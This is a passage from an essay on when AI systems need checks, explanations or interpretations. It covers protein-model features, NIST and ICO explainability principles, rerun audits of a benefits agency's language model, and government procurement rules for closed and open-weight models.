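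The features that do not match the database are more useful. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It also responded strongly to a protein whose entry did not list the pattern, and a second database confirmed that the pattern was there. Other features responded consistently to something that matched no existing label. Such a feature might reflect a biological regularity that nobody has described, or an accident of how the autoencoder divided up the activations. A biologist can form a hypothesis about what the proteins that activate the feature have in common and test it in a laboratory.

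The known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders matter less here than in an audit. They recovered few of the true features in artificial data, and they may miss most of what a model has learned. An auditor who misses a harmful feature may approve a harmful system, while a biologist who misses a feature only loses one discovery. If a feature turns out to mean nothing, the biologist will find this out in the experiment, after spending some laboratory time on it. Interpretation can be worth doing in this work even when it is unreliable, because it is used to suggest hypotheses that experiments then test.

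Testing ESM-2's predictions would not have produced these hypotheses. A high score shows that the model has learned something about proteins, but not what it has learned. Biologists could discover some of this by changing the inputs and observing how the predictions change, if they already had an idea of which letters to change.

### Choosing between a check, an explanation and an interpretation

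A check is enough when someone can verify each result without relying on the system, as with a proof in Lean. It is also enough when a system works under the conditions in which people tested it and its mistakes soon come to light, as with most weather forecasts. Requiring an interpretation of the model in these cases would take time, might reduce accuracy, and would add little to what the check already establishes.

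Scientists need an explanation of a result when they want to know why something is true, and people need one when they must choose between options or contest a decision. In science, the explanation is often about the subject being studied, such as storms, knots or earthquakes, and may not mention the model. Guidelines for researchers that cover only whether the model is explainable can easily leave out this kind of explanation.

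Researchers need to interpret the model itself when it contains a regularity that nobody has found elsewhere, as ESM-2 may, or when no available test covers how people will use it. For example, no available test covers using a neural model to project hurricanes in 2080. A researcher can start with physical experiments like Hakim and Masanam's, but a model that passes them may still rely on relationships that held in the training years and won't hold in a warmer climate. Current interpretability methods may not reveal this either, so the safer course for now is to compare the neural model with a physical one and investigate wherever they disagree.

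The standard should also be higher when a mistake could do more harm. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that greater risk calls for both more outside validation and more transparency. If the researcher's projection leads to a journal article, her colleagues can correct it later, but if a government uses it to decide how high to build a sea wall, the error may go unnoticed until there is a flood.

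## What standards a large model can meet

A forecaster can wait for the storm, but a benefits agency has to decide what to demand of a model before it signs a contract. A clause that requires the model to be "explainable" is of little use unless someone can test whether the model complies. For NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, broke the demand into four principles:

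- Explanation: the system delivers evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers planned for, and only when it is confident enough.

"Explanation accuracy" means faithfulness. The principles predate today's chatbots, and NIST no longer updates the web page for this work, *AI Research* (2020). The principles still work well as questions to ask about a language model.

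### The four principles and a language model

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a language model meets it easily. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could explain itself in a conversation where either side could ask follow-up questions, but any chatbot can now do this.

A large model can also meet the second principle. It can write one version of a refusal in plain language for the claimant and another with page references for the caseworker. The agency would need to test whether readers understand what the model writes, since people often feel informed by explanations that do not help them. It could show a draft letter to 50 volunteers and ask what they would send in to change the outcome. If most name the missing hospital records, the letter is meaningful in NIST's sense.

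Explanation accuracy is much harder to achieve. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy because a system can make the right decision but misdescribe how it reached it. They allow explanations to leave things out. "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" omits the reasons for the warning, which suits people who have only minutes to react. A refusal letter may omit most of what the model computed, but it must not cite a reason that played no part in the decision. No current model can guarantee that its own letters meet this standard, but people can test them by rerunning the model on altered files. Phillips and colleagues list several tests of this kind.

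Phillips and colleagues illustrate knowledge limits with a program that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, it should report that it found no bird, and given a blurred bird, it should report that the picture is too poor to name the species. A language model will often rate a claim even if half the file is missing, but the agency can set limits from outside the model. Ordinary software can stop incomplete files, and a person can take over if five runs on the same file put the claim in different queues. A model that is consistently wrong would still pass the five-run check. If the model states how confident it is, the agency can compare that figure with experienced reviewers' judgments. If the reviewers agree with only 70 of 100 ratings that the model called 90 percent certain, the agency shouldn't use the model's stated confidence to decide which claims skip human review. Phillips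 and colleagues found little research on evaluating knowledge limits.

### British and Australian guidance

In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), divides explanations into six types by subject: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Each type can concern the process (how people designed and run the system) or the outcome (what happened in one case).

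An agency using a closed language model could provide much of this. It knows who is responsible for the system, whom a claimant should contact for a review, and which documents it gave the model, though not everything in the training data. It can test the system's accuracy and monitor its impact. A fairness explanation for one claimant is harder, because the agency would have to find out whether the model treats similar claimants alike. The rationale is the hardest to provide, because the ICO expects an account in everyday language of how the model's variables and rules turned the inputs into the output, and nobody can give that account for a model with billions of parameters.

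The ICO's advice on choosing a model is stricter. In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, it advises organisations that process social or demographic data to prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes. It is more relaxed when organisations use biological or physical data only for scientific insight, such as to predict protein structures. It accepts that opaque models may be the only practical choice for some tasks, such as recognising speech, but only with additional tools that give meaningful information about the reasons for any given outcome, and it warns that relying too heavily on these tools may be misleading. A disability file mixes medical data with facts about a person's work and life, and the decision affects her directly, so a strict reading of this advice would rule out using a language model on the queue.

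Australia's technical standard for government AI requires less. Under Statement 5, *Provide explainability based on the use case*, the only thing agencies "must" do is explain the system and technology, including capabilities and limitations. They "should" explain outputs to end users, and how the system uses and shares data. An agency could therefore meet the mandatory requirement by describing its model well, without explaining any refusals.

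The Australian guidance on impact assessments, *Transparency and explainability*, comes closer to what a claimant needs. It advises agencies to consider whether they can trace the logic behind an individual output and identify the features that contributed to it. It also recommends contrastive explanations, which give the reason for one outcome rather than another. For language models, it suggests "prompt-based explanations", which presumably means asking the model. That alone would not meet the guidance's definition of explainability, which includes conveying the decision process accurately.

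### Six standards in order of difficulty

A contract can turn these principles into standards that somebody can check:

| Standard | Who can check it | How | Achievable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and documentation | Buyer, overseers, and the public if published | Compare the documents with a required list | Yes |
| Record of inputs, sources and model version | Auditor or appeal body | Pick a past claim and reconstruct what the model received and produced | Yes, if the contract secures the records |
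| Reasons that match the file and the rule | Caseworker, claimant or lawyer | Look up the cited page and the cited rule | Yes for plain facts, partly for judgments |
| Stated reasons that affect the output | Anyone who can run the same version | Change the stated reason, rerun, and compare | Yes, as a measured rate or for a single claim |
| Internal monitors that give warnings | Supplier, or anyone with access to the model's internals | Plant known problems in test files and count the alarms | Partly, as an extra safeguard |
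| Complete account of the mechanism | Nobody at present | Predict outputs from the account and test it by intervening in the model | No |

Documentation is easy to obtain but provides the least information about any individual claim. The Australian guidance suggests a short factsheet on the system, a datasheet on the training data, and a registry of who made each design decision and why. An appeal body could learn from these documents that the supplier tested the model on medical files, but not what happened in a particular claimant's case.

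An agency that uses a large model to help make decisions needs records of how each decision was made. Under Australian law, prompts, inputs and raw outputs may count as government records that the agency cannot simply delete. For a disability claim, the record would include the exact files and instructions the model received, any documents it retrieved, its version and settings, its output, and whatever the caseworker changed. The harder tests depend on this record because nobody can repeat the decision without it.

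Checking the reasons against the file and the rule is the most useful standard for a claimant preparing an appeal, but it shows only whether the reasons justify the rating. It would not expose the hostile remark about the claimant with back pain, because only the fourth standard concerns what caused the rating.

Internal monitors might catch an influence that nobody thought to test, but current ones miss things and raise false alarms. An agency could test a monitor by planting a hostile remark in each of 50 files and counting how many it flags. If it flags 40, it catches about 80 percent of similar remarks, but the test doesn't show how well it catches other kinds of problem. The agency therefore still has reason to do the reruns when the monitor flags nothing. A contract that demanded a complete account would exclude every large model or, more likely, lead suppliers to relabel something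 else as one.

### An audit of 200 claims

Suppose auditors draw 200 claims at random from those that the model rated "likely to fail". In each file, an engineer changes the fact that the draft letter gives as the reason. Where the letter cites only seven months of illness, for example, she adds records for five more. She then reruns the model, and the queue changes in 150 of the 200 claims. The rate, with its usual 95 percent interval, is

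$$\frac{150}{200} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{200}} = 0.75 \pm 0.06$$

or about 69 to 81 percent.

The agency can now report that changing the stated reason changes the rating about three-quarters of the time, for this version of the model and claims like these. An overseer can compare that rate with another supplier's, and a contract can set a minimum for it.

The auditors should first allow for changes that happen by chance. If they rerun unaltered files and the queue changes in 5 percent of them, some of the 150 changes would have happened anyway. Assuming chance changes are equally common in the altered files, the corrected rate is (0.75 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 74 percent. The auditors should also check the direction of each change, so that they don't count a claim that moved because of a clumsy edit as evidence.

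The rate does not show whether the letter to a particular claimant outside the sample is accurate. The agency cannot write "the system rated your claim likely to fail because of the missing records" based on a 75 percent average. But it could run the same test on every refusal before sending the letter. If the rating doesn't change, a caseworker who has not seen the rating could read the file from the beginning. Staff time would cost much more than computing, because someone has to write each alteration and check that it fits the rest of a 300-page file.

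Not all of the other 50 letters give false reasons. A letter might cite a claimant's seven-month illness when she also earned too much to qualify. Her claim will rightly still fail if the engineer corrects only the length of the illness. To test the stated reason, the engineer can correct the earnings first. If the claim still fails, but passes once the engineer also corrects the length of the illness, the stated reason was enough by itself to make the claim fail.

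Even in the 150 successes, removing a hostile remark might also have changed some of the ratings, and the letters would not mention it. To look for such hidden influences, the auditors have to change things that the letters leave out. If they rewrite all 200 personal statements in fluent English and no rating changes, they can be 95 percent confident that poor English affects fewer than about 1.5 percent of such claims, because $0.985^{200}$ is about 0.05. In an agency that handles 40,000 such claims a year, that could still be up to about 600 people, and the auditors have tested only for the influence they suspected.

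Accuracy is even harder to measure for small groups. If 20 of the 200 claimants used an interpreter and the rating changed for 15 of them, the rate is again 75 percent, but the confidence interval is 56 to 94 percent. To find out whether its letters are as accurate for these claimants as for others, an agency has to deliberately sample more of them.

Finally, the test measures the accuracy of explanations, not decisions. A model that wrongly required 18 months of illness could score 100 percent if every letter stated that requirement.

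### Leaving the rule to published code

The agency could avoid much of this testing by using the model only to extract facts and leaving the rest to readable rules, as Rudin's advice suggests. The model would fill in a form with, for example, five facts: when the illness began, the latest date on which a doctor recorded it, the date of the last treatment, the claimant's earnings, and whether her doctors agree that she cannot work. It would give a page number for each. Ordinary code, which the agency publishes, would then apply the rule. If the illness has lasted less than 12 months, the code would propose a refusal and give that reason. If the doctors disagree, it would send the claim to a caseworker.

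The explanation of the second step is faithful by construction, because the code uses only the form and the rule. The form has no box for the hostile remark, so the remark can affect the outcome only by making the model misread one of the five facts.

Mistakes also become easier to measure. Reviewers may disagree about whether a claim was "likely to fail", but they can check the date of the last treatment against the file. If the model gets each fact right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right in $0.98^5$, or about 90 percent, of claims. About one form in ten would then contain an error, which is too many to leave uncorrected, but the claimant can correct the form if the agency sends it to her before it decides.

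A model might still find fewer months of illness when a statement is in poor English, so the auditors would have to rewrite some statements and compare the forms. The code could also misstate the law.

The redesign helps less with claims that require judgment. If 60 percent of claims go to a caseworker because the medical evidence conflicts, the agency clears much less of its backlog than it hoped. It may then be tempted to add a box marked "able to work: yes or no" for the model to fill in. The model would then be making an opaque decision again, but the published rule would make it look transparent.

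### Access to closed models

Auditors can change a stated reason and rerun a closed model without seeing inside it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a thorough audit requires more access than this. With a model's parameters and activations, auditors can search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, study its internal workings, and retrain it to expose hidden behaviour. With the training data, code and the developer's own test results, they can better judge where to look for problems. Casper and colleagues add that developers can grant such access with little risk of leaks by combining technical, physical and legal safeguards.

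How much access an agency needs depends on the question. It can test whether seven months of illness affected a rating just by running the model. Internal access might help it find influences that nobody suspects, and the researchers who investigated Claude's unexpected replies in Russian needed both activations and training data to find the cause. But an agency would gain very little from full access if it had no one qualified to use it.

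Under US procurement policy, agencies mostly obtain documents about a language model. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget known as M-26-04, sets out what agencies are to request when they buy one. The minimum is an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for the supplier's standing instructions to the model, the results of bias tests, and features that make it cite sources. Where practicable, they should avoid requiring suppliers to disclose model weights.

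The memorandum is meant to establish that models are truthful and politically neutral, so it does not require suppliers to show that a model's stated reason affected its output. To enforce the relevant requirements, agencies should make them material to payment, so that an agency can end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a breach. Vought concedes that an agency buying through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to share information. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

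A newer contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, took effect on 19 October 2026 and is more useful for testing. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government reserves the right to run its own automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness and other factors it chooses, and to suspend use at any time. An agency could reasonably use this right to audit the reasons a model gives. Zava (2026) writes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the government can test the system in the form its own users have, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools.

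For systems that carry out several steps, the clause also requires a summary of recorded actions and retrieved sources. Zava quotes the clause's statement that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Few procurement documents make this distinction so clearly. The summary meets the standard for records, but an agency that presented it to a court as the model's reasons would contradict the wording of its own contract.

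Reruns also require that the model still be available. Zava notes that Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. If an agency had used that version to refuse a claim in September and the appeal came up in January, it could no longer test what had caused the rating. The GSA clause gives buyers time to test a replacement, at least 30 days for a major version, though the contractor need only make reasonable efforts to provide access. Testing a different model will not show why the old one produced its rating. An agency with a closed model should therefore run the test when it makes the decision and keep the result with the file.

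An open-weight model solves this problem because the agency can keep a copy for as long as appeals last. The agency can also install its own monitors and let an expert for the claimant run the same version. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA uses "open-weight" only for models whose parameters are public but whose training code and data are not. All three are public for a "fully open" model, which would let an auditor trace a fault to the training data. Wiley reports that contractors do not have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, but open-weight models are not exempt.

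An agency that runs its own model also has to pay for the computers, secure the medical files and hire people to maintain the system. The best closed models may read difficult files better. That advantage matters less if the model only has to find dates and earnings, and the agency can measure the difference on its own files before choosing.

### Whether to bar opaque models from decisions about people

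Some people would keep opaque models out of decisions about individuals altogether. Rudin's argument for inherently interpretable models lends support to this position, as does the ICO's advice on social data. A ban is easier to enforce than a duty to test well, and tests find only the influences that somebody suspects. A right of appeal helps only those who use it, and a person who is ill, poor or unsure of the language may accept a wrong refusal because the letter sounds final. Safeguards also take staff time, and an agency that bought a model to save staff time will be tempted to cut them.

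The opposing view is that public bodies may use such models if they test them, keep records and offer a real appeal. UK law has moved in this direction. The ICO describes the 2025 changes as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The ICO says the changes are now in force.

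The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), requires an organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement to explain that specific decision rather than repeat a general description of the system. The system should produce an audit trail of the key decision points. Spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the person affected must be able to start the review herself. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft in May (ICO, 2026), and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

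This version of "permit" is hard for a language model to meet. Organisations must understand the rules or factors behind a decision well enough to explain them, and a model's own account does not give them that understanding. They would need tests on the individual case, or the published code.

Supporters of permission can also point out that people would fail a strict test of explanation accuracy, because they partly reconstruct their own reasons. Phillips and colleagues cite experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. A rule that excluded every decision-maker who can't reliably explain their own decisions would also exclude all of the agency's caseworkers.

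The comparison is fair but incomplete, because bias in a model can affect every file in the country rather than just those on one caseworker's desk. Supporters can answer that a fault in a model is also easier to find and correct, since the agency can rerun thousands of old claims. That helps only if somebody reruns them, and the agency has little reason to look for its own wrongful refusals. The auditors therefore need to be independent and have a right to the records.

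The case for a ban is stronger for refusing claims. If the rule depends on plain facts, published code can apply it, and the agency does not need an opaque rating. If the rule requires judgment, the claimant is owed the judgment of someone who has read her file, and tests on the model cannot provide that. A ban on every use would go too far, because it would also stop agencies from using a model to find the right page among 300, and claimants who wait a year for a decision suffer from the delay.

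An agency might let a model speed up claims that are likely to be granted but leave every refusal to a person, because a wrong refusal can leave an ill person without income, while a wrong grant only costs public money. This can still be unfair if the model is less likely to identify valid claims written in poor English. Those claimants would wait longer, and they would have no refusal to appeal against. The agency would have to audit waiting times as well as decisions.
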